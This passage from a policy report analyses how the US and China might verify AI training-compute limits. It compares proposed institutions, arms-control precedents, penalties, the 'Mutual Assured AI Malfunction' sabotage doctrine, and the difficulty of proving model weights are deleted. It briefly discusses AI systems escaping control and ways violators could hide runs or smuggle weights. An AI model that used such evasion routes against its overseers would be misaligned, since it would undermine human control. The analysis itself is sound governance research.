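Defenders of the comparison reply that the agency would count chips and stop dangerous models before anyone trained them. Scher and colleagues concede that this would come too late for models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations each and had published the weights of many of them. The draft limits how much more anyone may train these models but doesn't try to recall them.

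The reply holds only while dangerous training takes many chips. Suppose it takes 10,000 H100s today and the requirement falls to a third of its previous level each year, the rate Scher and colleagues use. In just under six years, 16 H100s would be enough, and the draft leaves clusters of that size unmonitored. MIRI would therefore restrict research as well, but the IAEA offers little guidance on doing that.

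### Certifying countries instead of companies

International civil aviation relies on governments to supervise their own airlines, without international inspectors in every hangar. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets standards and audits how well each government does this. ICAO cannot ground a plane, but governments can refuse flights from countries that fall short. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for example, assesses other countries' regulators itself and can bar those countries' airlines.

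Trager and colleagues would apply this to civilian AI, without calling for a halt. An International AI Organization would certify jurisdictions, meaning countries or other territories with their own regulators. To qualify, a country would have to license three things:

- models trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations
- companies that train with more than a set amount of compute
- data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips

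Members would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified places and could refuse to sell chips to those places. The organisation could require members to write these trade restrictions into law before it certified them. Violators would then be punished unless countries acted together to prevent it, whereas normally the difficulty is getting countries to agree on a punishment.

The organisation might be a UN agency, an independent non-profit or a partnership between governments and companies. Its board might reserve seats for the countries with the most advanced AI. Trager and colleagues leave the voting rule open but mention weighted votes and decisions by consensus.

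In the Chinese case, the organisation's auditors would check whether China's regulator had the laws, staff and equipment to catch an illegal run. They would not visit the cluster themselves, and the regulator would judge this particular run. The arrangement is meant to protect secrets, on the expectation that an international body examining the best companies would spread what it learned. It suits two programmes that use different chips, because a Chinese regulator needs no American expertise to inspect an Ascend cluster. But the United States doubts the Chinese government's word, and would have to rely on it for the 25%.

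The trade penalty is also weakest between the United States and China. The United States already restricts sales of the best chips to China, and China turns away many chips that it could lawfully buy. A US import ban on Chinese goods made with uncertified AI would hurt more, but customs officers cannot tell which AI model helped design a product. Malaysia or Brazil would be much more exposed to the penalty because each needs chips from one side or the other.

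Trager and colleagues exclude AI that a state builds for its armed forces or intelligence agencies, because they expect agreement there to come slowly. An operator could therefore try to get around the limit by moving its work to an army site.

Under mutual recognition, the two countries could accept some of each other's test results without a world organisation. China already accepts foreign flight crews' licences if the issuing country meets ICAO's standards. Similarly, an American laboratory could accept a Chinese laboratory's result on, say, whether a model resists requests for help with a cyberattack, once each laboratory had watched the other run the test.

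Regulators keep the right to change their minds, as they did over Boeing's 737 MAX. After a second crash in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft two days before the United States. The FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020, and China's regulator took another year. Recognition broke down over one aircraft while the rest of the system kept working, which is about the best that could be expected of an AI version. Such a system would help much more with products and tests than with a limit on training, where a country could lose its military position because of a wrong answer.

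### A joint research laboratory

A laboratory in which both countries build AI together would make some verification unnecessary. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only organisation in the world legally allowed to develop advanced AI, with everyone else required to halt. Others have suggested a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory near Geneva, whose member states share the costs and each have one vote on its council.

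If the consortium alone could lawfully train large models, the dispute over the Chinese cluster would be simpler. Inspectors would only have to show that a large run had taken place. They wouldn't need to know whether the chips ran at 25% or 40%, because the run would be unlawful at either figure. A laboratory that worked alongside the national programmes would have no such exclusive right, though its staff could advise on what an Ascend cluster can do.

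Harack and colleagues rate agreements to pool resources as verifiable today, because partners in a shared institution can usually see what happens to their contributions. They cite the European Coal and Steel Community, which France, West Germany and four neighbours set up in 1951. Steel, like AI, was important for war, but the Community's founders were recovering from a war that one side had lost. The United States and China have no such reason to give up their own programmes.

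The founders would soon have to choose the laboratory's chips. If it used Nvidia's, China would rely on a supplier it distrusts, and Washington would be sending restricted chips to a project with Chinese staff. If it used Huawei's, the work would be slower and American engineers would have to learn new software. Two computing halls, one for each company's chips and software, would avoid the choice but require two versions of much of the code.

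The most serious criticism is that a single project concentrates power. Whoever controlled its weights might control the world's most capable system, with no competitor able to resist. Supporters answer that the race also concentrates power, and Scher and colleagues estimate that one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence built by a private company. That is a fair criticism of the race, but it doesn't make a single project safe. The two governments could encrypt the weights and each hold half of the key, so neither could run the model alone. This wouldn't protect anyone else if both governments agreed to use the model, or if an employee copied the weights while it was running.

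A safety research laboratory raises few of these problems. It could study published models, compare test methods and calibrate the two kinds of chip without access to either side's best systems. For the same reason, it would do less to slow a race.

### A commission that grows out of the dialogue

The current US–China dialogue could become a standing commission like those American and Soviet officials used for missiles. The two governments would be its members and would decide everything by agreement. Any inspectors would work for their own countries.

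It could grow one step at a time:

1. The duty officers for the incident channel meet regularly to review incidents.
2. Each side gives the other a list of its large data centres, with the number and type of chips.
3. Engineers run the same job on both stacks and agree on conversion factors.
4. Either side may put questions about a declared site.
5. Each side may visit a few sites a year and re-run samples of their work.

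At step four, the American commissioner could ask about the four-day run, and the Chinese commissioner could reply with the model's size and the amount of training data. Washington could not check either figure until step five. If the commissioners never agreed, each would report to its own government and the dispute would remain unresolved.

This design is the weakest on paper but the easiest to begin. Even Scher and colleagues suggest building up to their agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. An advocate of a halt and an official who wants only a hotline could therefore support the same first year of work and disagree later about where it should lead. The risk is that the two countries never get past the first stage. Tariff negotiators have run the talks so far, and they can reach a deal on goods such as soya beans without a list of data centres.

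### What the United Nations and others have set up

The multilateral bodies that deal with AI mostly advise, discuss or test. None can inspect the Chinese cluster.

| Body | Members | Powers | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 40 experts, who serve as individuals | Publishes assessments; makes no rules | Experts from both; the American government voted against the appointments |
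| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Open to all UN members | Discussion | Both may attend |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | China proposed it in July 2025, with headquarters in Shanghai | Intended to promote cooperation and help poorer countries use AI | A Chinese initiative without American backing |
| International network of AI safety institutes | Nine countries and the European Union at its founding in 2024 | Joint tests; no authority over companies | The United States was a founder; China was not |

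The General Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. Under its terms, the panel can have no more than two experts from any country and must inform policy without prescribing it. The Global Dialogue was scheduled to meet first in Geneva in July 2026 and then in New York in 2027. The safety institutes have since renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

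The Chinese proposal for a cooperation organisation fits a wider Chinese preference for the UN. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), published by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, calls for a global system centred on the UN. Academics from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge led the work, and contributors included people from Alibaba, Tencent and ZTE, but none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The paper also objects to export controls and "technological blockades". American proposals for a slowdown have come with calls for tighter export controls, so each side's preferred form of cooperation includes a demand the other rejects. Trump dismissed "globalist regulation" in November, so the US is unlikely to support the UN route for now.

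Critics of universal bodies say that they are slow, and the time taken to set up the scientific panel supports this view. Governments agreed to create the panel in September 2024, settled its terms in August 2025 and appointed its members in February 2026, almost 17 months after the initial agreement. If the compute used in the largest training runs grew at its usual rate, it increased about sevenfold in that time. The panel only writes reports, so an inspectorate would presumably take longer to set up.

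One way to move faster is to start small. Trager and colleagues suggest that a few countries could set up their organisation and admit others later, and that governments should settle its structure within six months of a summit. They note that the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which monitors elections, was created without a treaty. Another way is to let staff act before the Council does. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could lower a compute threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. This second approach still depends on neither member using its veto.

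If Chinese and American experts on the UN panel agreed on how to measure a training run, their governments could adopt the method without appearing to accept it from a rival.

### The countries outside the two programmes

A body with only the United States and China as members would leave out countries that together own about 18% of the world's AI compute by Epoch AI's count, which is more than China owns. It would also leave out suppliers, including Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, and the countries where Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips.

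Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. To press other countries to join, they propose that those outside the coalition be unable to buy AI chips or the machines to make them, while members could keep using existing AI under supervision. Other governments might join the Council's discussions and see secret information, but they could vote only if the United States and China admitted them to the Council.

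Argentina and Brazil long refused to join the nuclear non-proliferation treaty because of a similar inequality. MIRI's draft at least imposes the same training limit on its two leading members. But only those two would have inspectors with the right to approve training runs in other countries, and India or France might well object.

Supporters of a two-country body can argue that a first agreement between rivals is hard enough without involving another 190 governments. That seems right for incident warnings and calibration, but it is much less convincing for a limit on compute, because a Chinese company could carry out the disputed run on rented chips in Johor, Malaysia, where a two-country commission would have no right to send anyone.

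Taiwan needs a separate arrangement because Beijing would not accept it as a member. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the nuclear arrangement, in which Taiwan declares itself bound by the Non-Proliferation Treaty and admits international inspectors under an agreement with the IAEA and the United States. For countries with many data centres but few specialists, Trager and colleagues propose an international organisation that would monitor companies as a service. This would cost less than building a national regulator and might be more credible. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared outside inspection to lift safety, where a certificate from an outside inspector would reassure more people than one from the building's owner.

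### What two stacks need, and what remains a choice

The designs give very different answers to the American question:

| Design | Who checks the run | Who decides whether it broke the limit |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's coalition | American and Chinese inspectors, with a technical staff | Both governments, each with a veto |
| Harack and colleagues' devices and shared data centre | Equipment that both sides have examined | Open |
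| An IAEA for AI | International inspectors | A board, by vote |
| Certification of jurisdictions | China's own regulator | China's regulator first; other countries through trade |
| Joint laboratory with sole rights | Inspectors, who need only find a large run | The members |
| Bilateral commission | Nobody at first, then each side's officials | Both governments, by agreement |

Some features are necessary whichever design the governments prefer, because the two programmes use different chips and neither trusts the other.

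Each government needs its own inspectorate, because neither would rely on an international staff alone for a question this important. Each needs its own people at the other's sites, or at least its own copy of the records, and has to train some of its inspectors on the other's hardware.

A small joint technical staff could keep the registers, maintain the devices and run tests on both countries' stacks. American inspectors know Nvidia's chips and Chinese inspectors know Huawei's, so if they never work together, every dispute will set one country's experts against the other's. The staff should report measurements and leave accusations to governments.

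Before any run is disputed, the parties have to agree on a unit of computation, including how to count operations in each number format and how to convert each new chip's operations into that unit. In the Chinese case, they would also need to agree on the range of utilisation expected from a well-run Ascend cluster. If earlier joint tests had shown 35% to 45%, a claim of 25% would need an explanation.

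The two programmes would need a dispute procedure faster than a training run. If an operator has five days to answer a question, a four-day run could finish before the answer is due. The operator could pause the run while it answers, but this would idle machine time worth roughly $60 million a year, or about $800,000 for five days, at the prices used for the shutdown example. It could afford that once, but the other side could harass it with repeated questions. MIRI's draft allows twenty challenge inspections a year in each country, and the same number of questions, all directed at one site, could keep it idle for 100 days. The parties would therefore need a limit for each site as well as each country.

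The first agreement should say how third countries can join, including how their governments can declare data centres, admit inspectors and take part in decisions that affect them. Otherwise the two parties would have to renegotiate the agreement the first time a disputed run took place in a third country, such as Malaysia.

The remaining questions are ones that governments, not engineers, would have to settle: whether an outside board may rule against them, whether to open military sites, who pays, and what the institution is for. MIRI wants it to stop the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades, and Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis want a halt everywhere except inside one laboratory. Al Ramiah and colleagues want governments to be able to pause AI worldwide. Trager and colleagues would let companies keep building larger models under licence. The same inspectors and unit of measurement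 could be used to enforce a ceiling of 10²⁴ operations or one of 10²⁷, and the choice depends on how dangerous each government thinks the next model will be.

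## What happens when one side suspects cheating or withdraws?

Early evidence of cheating usually has an innocent explanation, and the accused government will offer it. Suppose the United States and China have banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations and compare their chip accounts every month. One month, the accounts show that 10,000 H100-equivalents have left a Chinese packaging plant but have not arrived at any declared facility. The chips may be in a warehouse or have been scrapped, or a hidden site may have begun training a model on them.

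The table shows the steps from the suspicion to an American response. The durations are invented, and the last column assumes that the chips run at 40% of their peak speed from day 0.

| Stage | How China could answer or delay | Ends on day | Operations by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous signal | Blame a clerical error and correct the accounts | 30 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Private query | Ask which chips Washington means and how it knows | 44 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |
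| Technical meeting | Postpone it, or bring complaints of its own | 89 | 3.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Special inspection | Argue about rooms and visas while moving the chips | 119 | 4.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Finding | Dispute the measurements | 149 | 5.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Response | Offer talks if Washington waits | 179 | 6.1 × 10²⁵ |

The training run passes the legal limit on the third day. If a dangerous model needs 10²⁶ operations, Washington responds almost four months before the model is finished. With 100,000 chips, the model would be ready on day 29, before Washington had sent its first question. Six months is also fast for arms control, where disputes have often lasted years.

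### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of each country, facing outwards, because a radar deep inside the country could help to guide missile defences. In July 1983 American intelligence found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and pointing across Soviet territory. Soviet officials told the treaty's consultative commission that the radar would track objects in space, which the treaty allowed. American specialists thought it was badly placed for that job, but it was unfinished, so nobody could observe it in operation.

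The United States made its accusation public in January 1984. The Soviet Union denied it and complained about American radars in Greenland and Britain. In September 1987 the Soviet Union let members of Congress tour the site, and the next month it halted construction. The United States then refused to conclude a new strategic arms treaty until the radar came down. In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar was a violation. Soviet planners had known this when they chose the site, which was cheaper to build on than a legal one in the far north.

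Satellites had found the radar while it was still under construction, so the six-year delay came from Soviet politics. The delay did little military harm, because the radar never went into service and workers could dismantle it in plain view. The same delay would be riskier with AI. If the compute used in the largest training runs kept doubling every six months, it would grow about 4,000-fold in six years.

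### What inspectors had missed in Iraq

Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and reported nothing wrong. They had no routine right to inspect the rest of the site, where Iraq was doing some of its secret work. After Iraq's defeat, the UN Security Council ordered it to open everything to inspectors. They found a large programme to enrich uranium with electromagnets, a method the United States had used for its first bomb and later abandoned.

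Iraq tried to delay the inspectors even then. In June 1991 soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors photographed lorries taking the magnets away. In September guards held a team in a Baghdad car park for four days because it refused to return documents about the weapons programme.

Before the Additional Protocol of 1997, the IAEA already had formal authority to request a special inspection of an undeclared site. Its Board confirmed this in 1992 and the following year demanded an inspection in North Korea, which refused and announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The protocol made wider access more routine. Inspectors can visit many more places with 24 hours' notice, or two hours for a building on a site where they are already working, and they can take swabs to test for traces of nuclear material.

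A similar rule would help most with the fourth stage in the table. If inspectors could visit any large building with a suitable power supply at a day's notice, nobody would have to make a formal accusation first, and the wait would fall from 30 days of argument to one day. The operator might still remove some chips, but it would have trouble hiding the racks, cables and cooling for 10,000 of them overnight.

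### The missile that talks could not settle

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Its inspections ended in 2001. In 2013 American officials raised concerns with Moscow about a Russian missile, and the following year they publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty. They did not name the missile, partly to protect their sources, and Russian officials replied that they did not know which one the Americans meant.

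Washington published the missile's Russian designation, 9M729, in late 2017. Russia then acknowledged the missile but put its range at 480 kilometres. In January 2019 it showed the launcher and the missile's container to foreign officers near Moscow. American officials stayed away because looking at a container doesn't reveal a missile's range. They said Russia had tested the missile to a prohibited range from a fixed launcher and to a shorter range from a mobile one, to hide that it could reach the prohibited range from a mobile launcher.

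The commission set up under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty met twice over Russia's alleged violation but did not resolve the dispute. The United States left the treaty in August 2019 and tested its own land-based cruise missile 16 days later. Russia has never admitted a violation. NATO governments accepted the American evidence, but not all of it is public.

Washington and Moscow had no agreed test of the missile's range. A dispute over how efficiently a cluster ran would raise the same problem, because both sides could agree on which chips it contained and still disagree about what those chips had done. An AI agreement would need to specify the test beforehand, along with the records that operators must keep for it. It should also require a side that raises a query to identify the chips or building it suspects, even if that reveals something about its sources.

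### How New START ended

Inspections under New START stopped during the pandemic, almost six years before the treaty's limits ended. In August 2022 Russia refused to let inspections resume, complaining that flight bans and visa rules kept its own inspectors out of the United States. According to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*, Washington accused Moscow of misusing a treaty provision that exempts some facilities from inspection.

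The two sides were due to discuss this in Egypt that November, but Russia called off the meeting a few days before. The treaty gave Russia 45 days to reschedule. It refused, citing American statements and actions over the war in Ukraine, according to the Arms Control Association. The State Department declared Russia noncompliant on 31 January 2023.

Three weeks later President Vladimir Putin suspended the treaty. This stopped the data exchanges, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*. Over the next few months the United States responded by withholding its own data and most of its notifications. Both governments said they would still respect the limits, but each had to rely largely on its own intelligence to check whether the other did.

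Uncertainty about Russia's warhead count was tolerable for a while because missile forces change slowly. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the State Department could no longer verify the count precisely, but judged that it was likely below 1,550 at the end of 2022 and that any earlier excess had not been militarily significant. By contrast, an estimate of what 100,000 AI chips had computed would be out of date within weeks.

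The treaty expired in February 2026. Moscow had offered to keep the limits, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant. No new limits have replaced them. Only a set of older risk-reduction measures survives, including notices of missile launches, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*.

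On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi signed a declaration in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) contains one point on nuclear weapons, alongside others on UN reform, fuel supplies and international courts. That point promises "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" but sets no limits and does not mention inspections. According to Kommersant, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said the next day that there were no grounds to say formal talks would begin, either with Washington alone or with Beijing as well. A week after the summit, Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov said no separate three-way consultations were planned, according to the Russian news agency Bashinform.

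China still wants the United States and Russia to make deep cuts to their nuclear arsenals first. Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*, puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads and the other two at more than 5,000 each. The United States has more AI chips than China, so Beijing could likewise demand that Washington make deep cuts to its chip stock first.

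### Suspension, sanctions and public findings

The simplest response to a violation is to stop complying too. International law generally allows one party to suspend a treaty after a serious breach by the other, and the United States needed no outside approval to withhold its New START data. But if a government responds to a secret training run by starting its own large run, neither side is observing the limit. The threat is also stronger against China, because the United States has roughly seven times as much compute. China therefore has more to fear from a race without limits than from most other penalties.

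A smaller response can preserve the limit. If one side cancels a visit, the other could cancel one too, or refuse to approve new data centres until visits resume. A fixed list of such steps would let officials respond within days, before their leaders decide whether to abandon the agreement.

Public findings are slower to have an effect. For years the Krasnoyarsk accusation gave Congress a reason to distrust Moscow, but it mattered most after Washington made the radar an obstacle to a treaty that Soviet leaders wanted. Publicising the INF missile persuaded America's allies but did not change Russia's behaviour.

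China could veto UN sanctions against itself, but a US–China agreement could contain its own penalties. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, if a party complained of a serious violation, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not prevent their return. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025. Washington and Beijing could similarly grant each other tariff cuts that lapse unless both renew them. Either government could then end the cuts by doing nothing, though it might do so over a trade dispute unrelated to AI.

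### Why two supply chains weaken trade penalties

Cutting off a violator's chip supply works only if the violator buys chips from its accuser. Suppose the violator has 2 million H100-equivalents and expects to add 1 million in the coming year. If half of the new chips come from the other side, an embargo leaves it with 2.5 million after a year instead of 3 million, or 17% fewer. If only a tenth do, it ends up with 3% fewer. Either way, the embargo doesn't affect the chips already installed, which could finish a prohibited run in weeks.

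Washington already withholds its best chips from China, and Beijing refuses many of the others, so a threat to cut off sales would carry little weight. To strengthen the threat, Washington would first have to sell China more chips and let Chinese companies become dependent on them. Supporters of export controls object that those chips would speed up Chinese AI, and Beijing has good reason to avoid the dependence.

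Getting around export controls reduces the penalty further. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. It also notes that DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 despite the controls. These examples show that the controls are leaky, but not that they have no effect, and a shortage of fast memory still limits Huawei's output.

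Controls on chip-making equipment should remain effective for longer, since Chinese factories still use foreign machines that need parts and servicing. Barnett recommends such controls to keep chip production concentrated in a few places, where inspectors can watch it. But an embargo also gives China a stronger reason to build its own machines. If it succeeded, the embargo would no longer work as a penalty, and chip production would no longer be concentrated.

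Penalties outside the AI stack do not depend on who makes the chips. The United States could exclude a Chinese company from dollar payments, and China could withhold the rare earth minerals that American manufacturers need. Either penalty would be expensive for the country imposing it, and both are already used as leverage in other disputes. Kang notes that the current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027 and that Trump had held off on some chip restrictions for fear of aggravating tensions. A government seeking a trade deal that month may be reluctant to find a violation.

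### Does the threat of sabotage already deter?

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the great powers already restrain each other without a treaty. If one state came close to an AI system that could give it lasting dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project rather than accept defeat or risk the system escaping control. Each state knows this, so a bid for dominance should look futile. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hatz describes it as an adaptation of mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

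The sabotage could start with spies learning how the project worked. An insider or hacker might then corrupt the training data so that the finished model performed badly. If that failed, the rival could openly attack the computers that control a data centre's power or cooling or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. The argument depends on attack being easier than defence. Large data centres are hard to hide, and the three authors think that burying one would add years of construction and enormous cost.

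Critics doubt that a rival would know when to strike. Satellites can show a building but not whether its chips are serving customers or training a system that could give its owner a decisive advantage, and a new algorithm might give no outward sign. Proponents reply that espionage against AI projects is relatively easy. That is plausible for a company with thousands of employees, but less so for a small military team working on isolated machines. Proponents also support mutual inspections, which would reduce the chance of an attack based on a mistake.

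The danger of escalation is harder to dismiss, because the target would belong to a nuclear power. A government that lost a data centre to missiles might retaliate against much more than data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that states explain in advance which steps they would take and in what order, and build large data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. These measures make war less likely to begin by misunderstanding, but a government that was attacked would still have an incentive to retaliate.

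Red lines are also hard to draw because AI improves in small steps, and no single step clearly marks dominance. The paper's main candidate is an "intelligence recursion", or very fast recursive self-improvement. But companies are gradually handing AI research over to their models, so the United States and China could disagree in good faith about whether a rival had crossed the line.

The case that MAIM describes the present is weak. Both countries continue to build data centres and train larger models, and neither has publicly named a point at which it would attack. The threat of attack might still deter an open, last-minute attempt at dominance, where the evidence would be clearer and the stakes higher. Hatz cites an argument that the nuclear non-proliferation treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other, so a shared fear of sabotage could help bring about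 an AI agreement.

Sabotage has a serious drawback as a way to enforce an agreement. An attacker could learn from inspection records where the chips are and how the site gets its power, and this danger is why states refuse inspectors in the first place. Even a successful attack may only delay the violator. The computer worm Stuxnet broke about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, and Iran soon replaced them. Barnett expects that leaders frightened enough to stop their own AI programmes would also be willing to use force against a violator. They might well be, but they would have to weigh their fear of AI against their fear of nuclear war.

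### Leaving with the chips

Arms control treaties usually let a member leave if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, New START required the same, and the INF Treaty required six months. These periods are short compared with the years it takes to develop and deploy a new missile force.

Withdrawal notice periods are long compared with a training run. A party that kept 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations 29 days after its obligations ended. It could use the notice period to prepare the code, training data and cooling, probably legally. Its rival could prepare as well, so notice would mainly prevent one side from getting a head start and would not give diplomats much time after the limits ended.

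A government can also avoid the notice period. Putin suspended New START without using its withdrawal clause. North Korea gave notice in 1993 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it lifted the suspension and claimed that its withdrawal would take effect the next day. It had already expelled the inspectors, and it tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

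The parties could lengthen the breakout time instead of the notice period. If they had shut down some of their chips, they could remove the large electrical transformers that supplied them. These can take two years or more to replace, and a government that left could not run all its chips until it replaced them. It might secretly stockpile transformers, but they are bulky and come from a limited number of factories, so inspectors could count them too.

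### Why nobody can prove that a model is gone

When the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar, American officials could watch it being taken down. If inspectors found an illegal AI model, they could watch an engineer erase the file and still not know whether another copy existed. A hash would identify the file but couldn't show whether it was the only copy, because every exact copy has the same hash.

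Inspectors can check that a particular device no longer holds the model. They fill a one-terabyte drive with a terabyte of random numbers and later check that it can return all of them. Random numbers cannot be compressed, so a drive that returns every one has no room left for anything else. This method only works on drives that inspectors know about, so it would not detect a copy that an engineer had taken home.

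Ordinary training makes it harder to find every copy of a model's weights. Barnett explains that developers run many copies of a model on different chips and save numerous versions during training. Tamper-proof logs might record all of these, but someone could still reconstruct the weights from a chip's electrical signals. The developer would be best placed to do this because it controls the machines. Barnett calls verifiable deletion of a model's weights an unsolved problem. It may be unsolvable in general, because searching known computers cannot rule out copies on others.

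After training a model, the violator would no longer need its large cluster. A model that took 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, which inspectors would struggle to find. After discovering a dangerous model, inspectors would have to monitor how its developer used even small groups of chips and watch for attempts to smuggle the weights out. Barnett warns that someone might have smuggled out a copy before this monitoring began.

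An AI agreement therefore cannot rely on reversing a violation, as the United States and the Soviet Union eventually did with the Krasnoyarsk radar. Its penalties have to stop a prohibited training run before it produces a model. After that, the injured side can demand compensation, such as the shutdown of some of the violator's chips, but it cannot regain its earlier position.

### Clauses that might help

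**Scheduled revision.** A training threshold has to fall as algorithms improve, and the two sides may never agree on how fast. The outcome then depends on the rule that applies when they disagree. If the old threshold stays in force, a government that wants looser limits can refuse to negotiate. If the threshold automatically falls to a third of its level each year, matching the lowest estimate of algorithmic progress, that government gains nothing by refusing. The two sides could still agree on another figure, but a government that dislikes the automatic cut may leave.

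A short agreement that expires automatically is easier to sign because neither side is committed for long. But an expiring agreement can run out of extensions. New START allowed only one, of up to five years, and the parties had used it by 2021. A known end date also encourages cheating in the final months, when a violator has little future cooperation to lose. Renewing a two-year agreement every year would avoid this, since limits and inspections would always continue for a year after either side refused to renew.

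The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests that China might voluntarily accept New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, because it is unlikely to reach that number. An AI agreement could also begin with a ceiling that neither side has yet reached. The ceiling would restrict little at first, giving inspectors time to practise, but it would soon start to matter because the largest runs triple in size in less than ten months. The Council also warns that its missile limit could become unstable without formal verification, and an AI ceiling would have the same weakness much sooner.

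A treaty can require inspections to continue for, say, two years after a party leaves, but North Korea showed how easily a government can expel inspectors. Separate agreements have a better record. Washington and Moscow still notify each other of missile launches under a 1988 agreement that is separate from New START, and neither cancelled it when New START collapsed. The US–China incident channel and the exchange of data centre lists should therefore have their own legal basis. If the limits failed, each government would at least have a recent list of the other's large data centres and a duty officer to call.
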